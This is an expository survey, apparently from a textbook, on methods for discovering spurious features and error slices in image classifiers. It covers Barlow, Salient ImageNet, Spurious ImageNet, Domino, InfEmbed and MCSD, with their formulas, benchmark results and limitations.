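Engineers need more than a rule such as "little greenery" to decide what to do about a failure, because the right response depends on whether the feature is spurious, like the greenery around a monastery, or overemphasised, like the stitching on a baseball.

Singla and colleagues suggest different repairs for spurious and overemphasised features. For a spurious feature, engineers can collect images that break the pattern, such as monasteries against varied backgrounds or Rhodesian ridgebacks without a collar. The model's ridgeback predictions are wrong 32% of the time when the picture shows no collar, compared with 21% overall. For an overemphasised feature, engineers can mask it in some training images, for example by covering the buckles on purses, so that the model has to learn the rest of the object.

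Barlow's output looks the same for both kinds, so a person has to tell them apart, and some cases are debatable. For example, a hog's colour is part of the animal, but many hogs are not pink, so a model that depends on colour may have been trained on too few brown ones.

### How often the search succeeds

Singla and colleagues ran Barlow on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked, for each tree, whether the most important leaf met the two thresholds. They measured importance by multiplying a leaf's error rate by its error coverage. These are the shares of classes in which the leaf qualified:

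| Model under test | Images grouped by | One split | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | True class | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Predicted class | 21.1% | 64.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | True class | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Predicted class | 78.7% | 80.4% |

As expected, the robust network's features explain its own errors better than they explain a standard network's errors. In one row, the share falls as the tree gets deeper, probably because further splits divide a large failing group into smaller ones that each contain less than 20% of the errors.

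For the standard network, which is the realistic case, a single derived feature identifies a sizeable failure in about three out of five classes. The 90% for deeper trees is less impressive because a leaf defined by three conditions is harder to describe, and because Singla and colleagues built and scored the trees on the same images. In a class with 40 errors, a leaf passes the coverage threshold with only nine of them, and a search over 20 features and three levels could find such a leaf partly by luck.

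### Whether people can interpret the features

A leaf is useful only if people can tell what its features mean. Singla and colleagues first tested whether crowd workers could. They took the robust network's best, middle and worst classes under both groupings, and for each class they chose the ten features with the highest mutual information with errors. This gave 1,200 visualisations, which 312 workers described and rated in 5,971 answers. The workers received 50 cents an answer, about $3,000 in total.

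More than 800 of the features averaged ratings above 3 both for ease of understanding and for the workers' confidence in their descriptions. Workers found heatmaps the most useful view in 43% of the answers, feature attacks in 18%, and the two together in 32%. They chose neither in the remaining 7%, and "neither" was the majority answer for only 11 features.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a feature, not whether they were right. Workers found one feature for the class "scuba diver" easy to describe, but their descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "square face".

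In the second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with Barlow. They imagined that they were about to deploy the robust ResNet-50 and had to find out where it failed. Each looked at two groups of images, one chosen because crowd workers had found its features easy to describe and one chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe the features of both. The other four struggled because a feature combined several concepts, such as sky and wires, or because they could not see how the images related to the feature's value. They wanted more than five example images.

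Several participants noticed shortcuts they had not expected. One concluded that the model was using hair to recognise seat belts, and another that it could recognise water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. When asked about next steps, most said they would collect more data. The study is good evidence that engineers get ideas from Barlow's output, but weaker evidence that they find failures they would otherwise miss, because no participants did the same task without Barlow and nobody carried out the proposed repairs.

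### Judging features instead of images

Barlow looks for features associated with errors, so it misses shortcuts that lead to correct predictions. If every duck in the dataset sits on water, a model can classify ducks by the water and make no mistakes. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) use the same robust features to look for such shortcuts, but they choose the features differently and ask people different questions.

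They chose features without considering errors. For each class, they took the images that the robust network assigns to it, averaged each feature over those images, and multiplied the average by the feature's last-layer weight for that class. The product is the feature's average contribution to the class score. They kept the five features with the largest contributions.

They then asked workers whether each feature focuses on part of the object, a separate object or the background. If most of the five workers chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core. Singla and Feizi had tried defining a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing what the object is, but workers in that trial marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog.

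This method saves a lot of labelling because people judge features instead of individual images, and the network then computes each feature's value for every image. Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs and required 5,800 judgements, costing $580 at ten cents each. Asking five workers about five attributes on each of the roughly 300,000 training images in those classes would take about 7.5 million judgements. The cost of judging features does not depend on the number of images, so the savings grow with the size of the dataset.

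The workers marked 160 features as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, which suggests that a longer search would have found more.

A judgement based on five images is useful only if the feature means the same thing in other images. To check this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of each class with the highest values of a spurious feature and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these, with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

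Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to add noise to the regions that a feature highlights, and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by less than 5. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the surroundings directly.

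*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. The 5,000 pairs required 25,000 judgements. Judging by the reported pay of about $8 an hour, each took around 45 seconds, or about 310 hours in total. Workers marked 630 features as spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. The check on other images was stricter than before because it covered the top 260 images of each class. Core features passed 96% of the time and spurious features 87%, so about one in eight spurious features did not clearly keep its meaning.

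The larger study also corrected an earlier conclusion. Singla and Feizi had found that four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the object, and inferred that the networks hardly distinguish the two. But the two measurements used different images, and the highlighted regions overlapped. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi used the same images for both and treated everything outside the object as its surroundings. A standard ResNet-50 then lost 8 points of accuracy from noise on the surroundings and 35 from noise on the object. Ordinary networks use shortcuts, and depend on them for some classes, but overall they rely mainly on the object.

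Spurious features are also not always harmful. A flame, for example, can help a model recognise a matchstick that is mostly outside the picture. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared the images that the robust network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher values on the spurious features and lower values on the core ones, which means the spurious features were misleading the network. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed.

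*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) later used these judgements to sort the images of each class by how strongly they show its spurious features, which takes only one run of the robust network over the collection. The sorting has to be done class by class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Flowers, for example, are core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

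### Features that trigger a class on their own

A spurious feature does the most damage when it is enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call such features harmful in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Their main example is the hummingbird feeder. It is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird images, and networks trained on ImageNet label photographs of the feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird. This failure barely affects test accuracy, because every test image shows one of the 1,000 classes, so few show an empty feeder. For the same reason, Barlow would be unlikely to find it.

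Neuhaus and colleagues argue that single features are poorly suited to finding failure modes. A robust ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, so some serve several unrelated classes, and the most important features for one class often respond to nearly the same images. For hummingbirds, none of the five features that Singla and Feizi's method selects represents the feeder.

Their alternative combines features. They multiply each feature by its weight for the class, then apply principal component analysis to the training images of that class. This standard technique finds the combinations along which the images differ most, and keeps those combinations distinct from one another. The class score of an image is then a constant plus the sum of what each component contributes:

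score for the class = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes it to raise that component's α. It keeps the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone is probably enough for the network to predict the class. The network must be robust here too, because with a standard one the program would turn the grey image into meaningless noise.

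A machine learning researcher inspected ten components for every class, using the generated picture, the five strongest training images and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful spurious features in 233 classes remained. The process required far less labour than Salient ImageNet, but it relied on one expert's judgement instead of five votes.

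Neuhaus and colleagues then tested the features on real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another public collection, by their α values and looked for ones that showed the spurious feature without the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car" and pictures of plants "koala". They also labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, which have their own class in ImageNet.

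The team built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from such photographs, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. They score a network by how well its class probability separates these pictures from real images of the class, using the AUC, where 1 is perfect. The robust network scored 0.63. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.75 and 0.88, and several that were pretrained on larger datasets scored about 0.92. These scores are lower than they would be on randomly chosen photographs of feeders or graffiti, because the team included a picture only if at least two of the four original networks had misclassified it. The test is hardest for the robust network, which was one of those four and also supplied the features.

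Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes. It still lists more features overall, 630 against 322, because it counts anything outside the object, whether or not it can mislead a network. Neither search is close to complete, and each found features that the other missed.

Neuhaus and colleagues use the same equation in a repair called SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It removes each harmful component's contribution whenever that contribution would raise the class score. SpuFix raised the robust network's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. It also works on other networks, by finding the direction in their features that best matches each component, but the gains are smaller. The Spurious ImageNet score of ConvNeXt-L, a large ordinary network, rose from 0.803 to 0.819 with no change in accuracy.

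*SpurLens* (2025) uses the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. It has GPT-4 propose 32 candidate features for each class instead of reusing the dataset's features. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the candidate with the largest effect was a net for one model, a fishing rod for another and reeds for a third.

### What the features leave out

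Barlow's rules usually concern images in which a feature is weak, but people name the feature after seeing the images in which it is strongest. The purse threshold of 0.3641 falls near the middle of the purses' feature values. Calling the leaf "purses without a buckle" therefore requires assuming that a feature whose highest values indicate buckles measures buckles over its whole range.

Zimmermann and colleagues give reason to doubt this. In their main experiment, workers chose between the images that activated a unit most and least strongly. When they replaced these with slightly less extreme images, the workers' accuracy dropped sharply, although the example photographs were the same. They ran this version on only two networks, both non-robust, so accuracy may drop less for robust features. Singla and colleagues looked at a few random errors from the purse leaf and saw no buckles, but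 showing that the name is right would require labels on a larger sample from both leaves.

The need for a robust network is a practical obstacle. Adversarial training is slower than standard training, because every update requires a search for damaging changes, and the resulting network is less accurate. The two robust ResNet-50s in Neuhaus and colleagues' comparison classify about 57% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 81% for a standard one. The buckle feature comes from Barlow's robust network, which misclassifies 73% of the purses. To apply the method to X-rays, a hospital would first have to train a robust network on them. If that network did not respond to the subtle signs of disease that the hospital's own model uses, no feature would represent them and Barlow could not report them.

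Robust networks may also rely on different shortcuts from the networks under test. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi scored 42 networks on how much more they depend on the object than on its surroundings. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.46 and a mildly robust one 0.48, but one adversarially trained at the strength Barlow uses scored 0.31. A search that starts from such a network could therefore exaggerate the importance of backgrounds. Neuhaus and colleagues answer this concern for their own features by showing that ordinary networks fail on the same photographs.

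Some attributes have no specific location in an image, so a heatmap cannot mark them. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples, and warn that their approach may not find shortcuts based on such attributes. A search based on derived features might therefore miss the failures that *Gender Shades* revealed with a list of only two attributes.

Barlow also analyses training images, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. At the same error rate, that would leave about 15 misclassified purses, too few to find a pattern among 2,048 features. But a model has already learned from its training images and may fail differently on new ones. Some of the errors also come from ImageNet's class definitions. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two overlapping classes called "maillot". This overlap probably explains much of the 66% error rate for "maillot".

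A low value of the buckle feature is correlated with errors on purses but may not cause them. Purses without buckles may more often be soft pouches or beaded evening bags, and the model may misclassify those because of their shape. If so, masking the buckles in the training images would help little. Engineers could test this by editing buckles out of correctly classified images and running the model again, much as Singla and Feizi added noise to the water around the drakes.

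## Grouping errors by their position in an embedding

Barlow examines a network's features one at a time. Most other slice discovery methods use all the features together, as an embedding, and search it for regions where the model makes many errors. Researchers hope that the images in such a region share something a person can recognise.

Plumb and colleagues observe that every such method requires three choices. The first is which network supplies the embedding, either the classifier under test or a different one. The second is whether to compress the embedding, for instance from 2,048 numbers to two, since points are usually easier to group in fewer dimensions. The third is the rule for forming groups, which determines how much the model's errors count relative to image similarity.

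### Clustering the images of each class

GEORGE, the algorithm that Sohoni and colleagues use to retrain models, uses embeddings from the classifier being tested and processes one class at a time. It reduces each embedding to one or two numbers with UMAP, a standard technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and then clusters the results. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

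Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Small clusters are often the rare subsets on which the model fails, so GEORGE also divides the images into more clusters than the score recommends. It keeps the small clusters this reveals, except those that look spurious.

One test of GEORGE used a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, with an AUC of 0.957. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with a patch from those without. In 70% of the runs, it also split the benign images without a patch into two groups. At least 77% of the lesions in one of these groups had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUC on lesions that required a biopsy was only 0.875, so the overall figure would mislead a clinic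 that used it to set the threshold for a positive result.

However, GEORGE's clusters are often too mixed for a person to interpret. In a test on CelebA, a classifier for blond hair did badly on blond men, who make up 6% of the blond people. The best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its images. This is more than twice their usual share and enough to help with retraining, but an engineer looking through the cluster would mostly see women.

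Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, also works on one class at a time and uses the classifier's own embedding. It reduces each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map with scvis, a technique biologists use to distinguish cell types. It then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. Two images close together on the map can therefore end up in different groups if the classifier is confident in the correct class for only one of them.

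PlaneSpot forms the groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 40 errors among 80 images scores 20, and a group with 10 errors among 10 images scores 10.

Plumb and colleagues tested these design choices on SpotCheck, their collection of artificial images of simple shapes, using models in which they had planted failures. With scvis, PlaneSpot found 85% of the failures in two dimensions but only 53% in 16. With principal component analysis, which preserves large-scale distances better than neighbourhoods, it found 70% in two dimensions. On photographs, it found 48% in two dimensions with scvis and 33% with principal component analysis. On 20 models used for tuning, adding the confidence coordinate with *w* = 0.025 raised the share of failures found from 57%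 to 95%.

When PlaneSpot missed a failure, it had often merged that failure with another. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for ten models where this was the main problem, and in eight of them the failures were easy to tell apart by eye. In those cases, the clustering step had lost information that was still there after compression. An engineer might therefore do better by exploring the map directly.

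### Searching only where the model does badly

GEORGE and PlaneSpot divide up all the images of a class, including the many that the model gets right. Another approach is to search only for regions with high loss. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do this by moving a ball through the classifier's embedding space. The ball has a centre μ and a precision τ, and a higher precision makes it smaller. Each image gets a weight that is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge:

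*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ × ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here *x*ᵢ is the image's embedding. With ℓᵢ as the model's loss on the image, Spotlight chooses μ and τ to solve

maximise (Σ *k*ᵢℓᵢ) ÷ (Σ *k*ᵢ), subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*

Spotlight maximizes the average loss inside the ball. Without the minimum size *S*, the best ball would contain only the image with the highest loss. For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the data, so on 50,000 images the weights must add up to at least 1,000. The search starts with a ball that covers every image and gradually shrinks it, which takes less than a minute on one GPU. To find another group, Spotlight lowers the loss of the images in the groups it has already found and searches again.

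d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a network that predicts the perceived gender of faces. The five groups it returned consisted mainly of faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. The collection's labels for age and race, which Spotlight had not used, confirmed the demographic patterns. GEORGE's clusters for the same network mixed camera angles and lighting conditions, and the images in each had little in common except the gender label.

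On ImageNet, Spotlight returned groups such as tools, dogs and people at work. Each group spans several classes that the network confuses with one another. GEORGE cannot find such groups because it only divides existing classes. The results were less useful for chest X-rays, where Spotlight found images with very high contrast and images with a letter "R" at the side. D'Eon and colleagues could see both patterns just by looking at the images with the highest loss.

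Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction in the embedding instead of a region. They take the CLIP embeddings of a class's images, mark each image as correctly or incorrectly classified, and train a support vector machine to separate the two. This standard method finds the flat boundary that best divides two sets of points. The score of an image with embedding *z* is

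score = *v* · *z* + *b*

where *v* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and *b* is a constant. Images far along *v* on the wrong side of the boundary are the clearest examples of the failure. CLIP represents text in the same space, so a phrase can get a score too, and phrases that score like the clearest failures serve as descriptions. This is the method that Gannamaneni and colleagues tested on CelebA under the name SVM FD.

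A direction is easy to compute and ranks every image, but it gives only one failure per class. If two failing groups lie on opposite sides of the correctly classified images, no single flat boundary can separate both groups from those images. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore do not count this approach as a slice discovery method.

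### Domino's mixture model

Domino combines the two approaches. It divides up all the images, as GEORGE and PlaneSpot do, but the model's mistakes directly affect which images are grouped together. Eyuboglu and colleagues start with CLIP embeddings and use principal component analysis to compress large ones to 128 numbers. They then fit a mixture model to the images' embeddings *z*, their correct labels *y* and the classifier's predictions *ŷ*.

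The mixture model assumes that each image belongs to one of 25 groups. Each group has a size, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a probability for each correct label, and a probability for each prediction. Within a group, the embedding, label and prediction are independent of one another. Domino chooses all these quantities to maximise the log-likelihood:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group *j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

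The outer sum runs over images and the inner one over groups. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino is an ordinary mixture model that ignores errors.

Domino fits the model by repeating two steps. It first calculates the probability that each image belongs to each group, which is proportional to the product inside the inner sum. It then updates each group's size, centre, spread, labels and predictions, weighting each image by these probabilities.

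To see what γ does, suppose that a misclassified image could belong to group A or group B. Its embedding is 20 times as likely in B as in A. The classifier's wrong prediction has a probability of 0.8 in A, where this mistake is common, and 0.1 in B, where it is rare. The two groups are the same size and have the same label probabilities, so those factors cancel.

| γ | Score for A | Score for B | Probability that the image belongs to A |
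|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 × 0.8² = 0.64 | 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 | 76% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 moves the image into the group that shares its error, even though it looks more like the images in B. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10, which makes sense because small differences add up over 128 dimensions. Suppose that in each dimension, the image's squared distance to B's centre is 0.25 less than to A's, in units of the groups' variance. The embedding then favours B by e¹⁶, or about nine million to one, but at γ = 10 the prediction outweighs this, favouring A by 8¹⁰, or about a billion to one.

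Too high a γ produces groups with many errors and no common theme, and too low a γ produces coherent groups on which the classifier performs well. A high γ can also fill a group with the errors from a region where the classifier is usually right, as in the example of the zebras with people. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to adjust γ after looking at the groups. In Plumb and colleagues' tuning runs on artificial images, Domino found 48% of the planted failures at γ = 5, 72% at γ = 10 and 60% at γ = 20. They could calculate these percentages only because they already knew the failures, which engineers with a real model do not.

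After fitting the 25 groups, Domino returns those where the predictions differ most from the labels. For each class, it takes the absolute difference between the share of a group's images with that label and the share with that prediction, then adds these differences across classes. If 90% of a group's X-rays are labeled as showing a collapsed lung but the classifier reports one in only 30%, the difference is 0.6 for each of the two classes (collapsed lung and no collapsed lung), and the total is 1.2.

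This score works only if most errors in a group are of the same type, either missed cases or false alarms. Suppose half of a group's X-rays show a collapsed lung and the classifier gets every image wrong. It then reports a collapsed lung only in the other half, so the actual and predicted shares are equal and the score is zero. Domino reduces this risk by starting each group with images that nearly all have the same combination of label and prediction, such as missed collapsed lungs.

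### Finding a phrase for each group

Domino describes a group by comparing it with a long list of phrases. It averages the embeddings of the images in the group, giving more weight to those that fit it best. It then subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and scores each phrase by the dot product:

score of a phrase = phrase embedding · (group average − class average)

The phrase with the highest score becomes the description. The subtraction leaves whatever distinguishes a group of misclassified cars from other cars. Without it, the best match for the group might be "car".

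Eyuboglu and colleagues built a different list of phrases for each kind of image. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman", and had a language model fill them in. For chest X-rays, they used about 160,000 texts from doctors' reports. Single words can't describe a failure that involves two attributes, and texts from medical reports cover only what doctors write down.

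Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on photographs, using classifiers with known failures. A description from Domino counted as correct if it gave the name of the failing slice or a synonym.

| Cause of the failure | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The top phrase is right more than a third of the time, which is far better than chance with thousands of words to choose from. It is still wrong more often than not, although some of the answers counted as wrong may have been close, so it makes sense for an engineer to read several of the top phrases and look at the images too.

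### Which embedding to use

The five methods make their three choices differently:

| Method | Embedding | Compression | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The classifier's own | One or two dimensions | Clusters within each class |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | Two dimensions | Clouds of points on a map, with confidence added |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | None | One region of high loss at a time |
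| Failure directions | CLIP | None | A flat boundary between right and wrong answers |
| Domino | CLIP or a medical equivalent | Up to 128 dimensions | Clouds of points, with labels and predictions added |

The classifier's own embedding encodes the features the classifier relies on, such as chest drains, but it may contain no information about an attribute that was rare in training or irrelevant to the classes. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies birds by whether the background is land or water. Its embedding would mostly encode the background, so Spotlight could do little to separate the kinds of bird.

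An outside model such as CLIP may represent concepts that the classifier ignores. It can also miss concepts, especially when the images differ from its training data.

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino the same. They measured precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical images in a found group that belong to the true failing slice. Some tests used simulated classifiers, which are lists of predictions with errors concentrated in one slice. In those tests on photographs, CLIP scored 0.57, about 0.09 more than BiT, a network pretrained on a large image collection without text. An untrained network scored about 0.34.

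With real classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, both scoring nearly 0.15 higher than the classifier's own embedding. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by correlations, as one would expect if the classifier's features encode the attribute it relies on. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own embedding also did worst on rare slices and wrong labels but was competitive on correlations.

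The tie between CLIP and BiT suggests that, at least for photographs, taking features from a separate model matters more than whether that model was trained on text. Jain and colleagues likewise found that features from Inception, an older ImageNet network, worked only slightly worse than CLIP's for finding failure directions. CLIP's main advantage, then, is that it can also name the groups.

Jain and colleagues also tried the classifier's own embedding, with poor results. The boundary between right and wrong answers closely followed the classifier's confidence, so it added little to the confidence scores. The classifier had also fit its training images perfectly, so the boundary marked all of them as correct, including those from the minority group on which the classifier fails. The researchers therefore could not use the boundary to give these images more weight in retraining.

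Embeddings from outside models do not always work better than the classifier's own. When Sohoni and colleagues gave GEORGE the BiT embedding on CelebA, the share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from about 14% to 93%. Yet on their other three image datasets, retraining worked better with the classifier's own embedding. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino recovered 64% of the planted failures in artificial images with CLIP and 80% with the classifier's own embedding. CLIP may have done worse because these pictures of striped squares and circles are too unlike the internet images it was trained on.

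An outside model's embedding is the better starting point for ordinary photographs, particularly if the suspected problem is a rare kind of image. The classifier's own embedding is safer for kinds of images that no general model was trained on. Both take little compute, so engineers can run a search with each and compare the groups.

### Grouping images by their link to the training data

The methods so far treat a group of images as coherent if they lie close together in the embedding. Wang and colleagues instead propose that the model should be wrong about all the images in a group for the same reason. Their method, InfEmbed, defines that reason in terms of the training images that pushed the model towards its answer.

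It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image *z* would change if one removed a training image *z*′ and retrained the model:

influence of *z*′ on *z* = ∇loss(*z*′)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇loss(*z*)

Each gradient ∇loss describes how small changes to the network's weights would alter the loss on that image, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Let *E*(*z*) be the list of influences of every training image on *z*. InfEmbed aims to divide the test images into groups that minimise

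the sum, over all pairs of images in the same group, of ‖*E*(*z*) − *E*(*z*′)‖²

For ImageNet, each list of influences would have over a million entries. Wang and colleagues therefore compute an embedding of about 100 numbers per image, chosen so that the dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence between the images. They prove that images with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences. They cluster the embeddings with *k*-means.

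A simplified case shows why the groups tend to contain one type of error. If one considers only the network's last layer and ignores *H*, the similarity of two images is

(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′)

where *x* is the image's list of features, *p* the predicted class probabilities, and *y* a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take two cat pictures that the model calls "dog" with 90% probability. For both, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. If the model instead gives one of the pictures a 90% probability of "cat", the factor is 0.18. For a cat called "dog" and a dog called "cat", it is −1.62. InfEmbed therefore separates kinds of error without a weight such as γ.

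Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a standard ResNet-18 and 5,000 ImageNet test images, asking for groups of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy. It returned 25 groups containing 954 images in total, on which the network's accuracy was 34.9%. The network's overall accuracy was 69%, so these groups contain about 40% of its errors.

One of the groups mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. InfEmbed can list the training images that did most to raise the loss on a group, and for this group they all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Without that list, a person would probably dismiss the group as incoherent. In another test, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to all the training X-rays of one age group, and the model then failed on unmarked X-rays from that age group. About 80% of the most harmful training images came from the marked set.

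This information is useful for repairs, but it is hard to get. Domino needs only the images, labels and predictions, so it works on a commercial product. InfEmbed needs the network's weights and training data, and it takes so much computation that Wang and colleagues used only some of the layers for ImageNet. A person still has to work out what the harmful images have in common.

InfEmbed found 91% of the planted failures in Wang and colleagues' version of SpotCheck, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. However, 15% of the groups InfEmbed returned were false alarms, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

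### Measuring coherence without slice labels

Tests with planted failures measure coherence by checking whether a group the method finds matches an already labelled slice, so they penalise a method for finding a real failure that nobody labelled. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that needs no slice labels.

Yu and colleagues link each image to its *k* nearest neighbours in an embedding from a pretrained network. The manifold compactness of a group is the average number of these neighbours that belong to the same group as the image, so its maximum is *k*. Larger groups contain more of their members' neighbours by default, so Yu and colleagues compare only groups of the same size.

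The measure relies on short-range distances because images may lie on a curved surface in the embedding space, where the straight-line distance between far-apart points is not very informative. Yu and colleagues tested it on CelebA by dividing the faces by hair colour and gender. Compactness rose each time they narrowed a group, as a measure of coherence should. Variance, which depends on straight-line distances, should have fallen but sometimes did not.

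Their search method, MCSD, includes compactness in its objective. Each image gets a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and MCSD chooses the weights to solve

maximise Σᵢ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image *i*, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise, and α is the largest share of the *n* images that the group may contain. The first term favours images with high loss, the second favours images that are neighbours of each other, and λ sets the balance between them. A standard optimisation program solves the problem, and the images with the largest weights form the group. MCSD can repeat the search on the remaining images to find more groups.

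Both newer methods beat Domino on photographs from the test collection that Eyuboglu and colleagues built. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Comparison by | Method | Correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

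We cannot tell from the table whether InfEmbed or MCSD is better, because Domino's scores differ by up to 0.13 between the two papers. Yu and colleagues did not include InfEmbed in their comparison. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence because MCSD optimises compactness. Its precision scores are more convincing because they depend on labels that the method did not use.

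On CelebA, a classifier recognised 76.4% of blond people as blond. MCSD returned a group on which the classifier's accuracy was 33.8%, and all the images that Yu and colleagues sampled from the group showed men. Domino's group had a similar accuracy, 34.6%, but was more mixed, with men in just over half of the sampled images. Spotlight's group had the lowest accuracy, 26.3%, and was the least compact.

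MCSD needs only the loss on each image, so it also works for object detectors. In a collection of driving scenes, the groups it found for pedestrians and for traffic lights both consisted of images taken at night. The detector's average precision, a standard detection score, was 53.8% on the pedestrian group and 71.4% on pedestrians overall.

Even in a compact group, the feature that the images visibly share may not explain the model's errors. In a collection of chest X-rays, MCSD found a group of sick patients whose sampled images were all frontal views. The model recognised 31.5% of the patients in this group as ill, compared with 45.5% of all sick patients. But frontal views are the most common kind of chest X-ray, and the group contains only some of them. The model may do no worse on frontal views in general, and these patients may share something else that the embedding doesn't capture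 and a non-specialist can't see.

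## Having language models propose the attributes

Domino finds a group of errors first and names it afterwards. Other methods reverse this order. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls this approach "tag-then-slice". A model captions the images or suggests attributes, a vision-language model labels every image, and a search program looks for words associated with errors. Nobody has to list attributes or label images by hand.

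### Keywords from captions

The simplest version looks for keywords. Bias-to-Text, from *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo et al., 2023), takes the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong, captions them with an off-the-shelf model, and extracts up to 20 common words or short phrases from the captions.

Many of these words describe the class and not the failure. Captions of misclassified waterbirds often mention a bird, but so do captions of the waterbirds that the classifier recognised. Bias-to-Text therefore uses CLIP to score each keyword:

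score = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images

Kim and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a test collection in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. For the waterbirds the classifier missed, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, "forest" 2.27 and "bird" −0.09. They also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. However, they calculate both numbers from the same CLIP similarities, which weakens the correlation as evidence.

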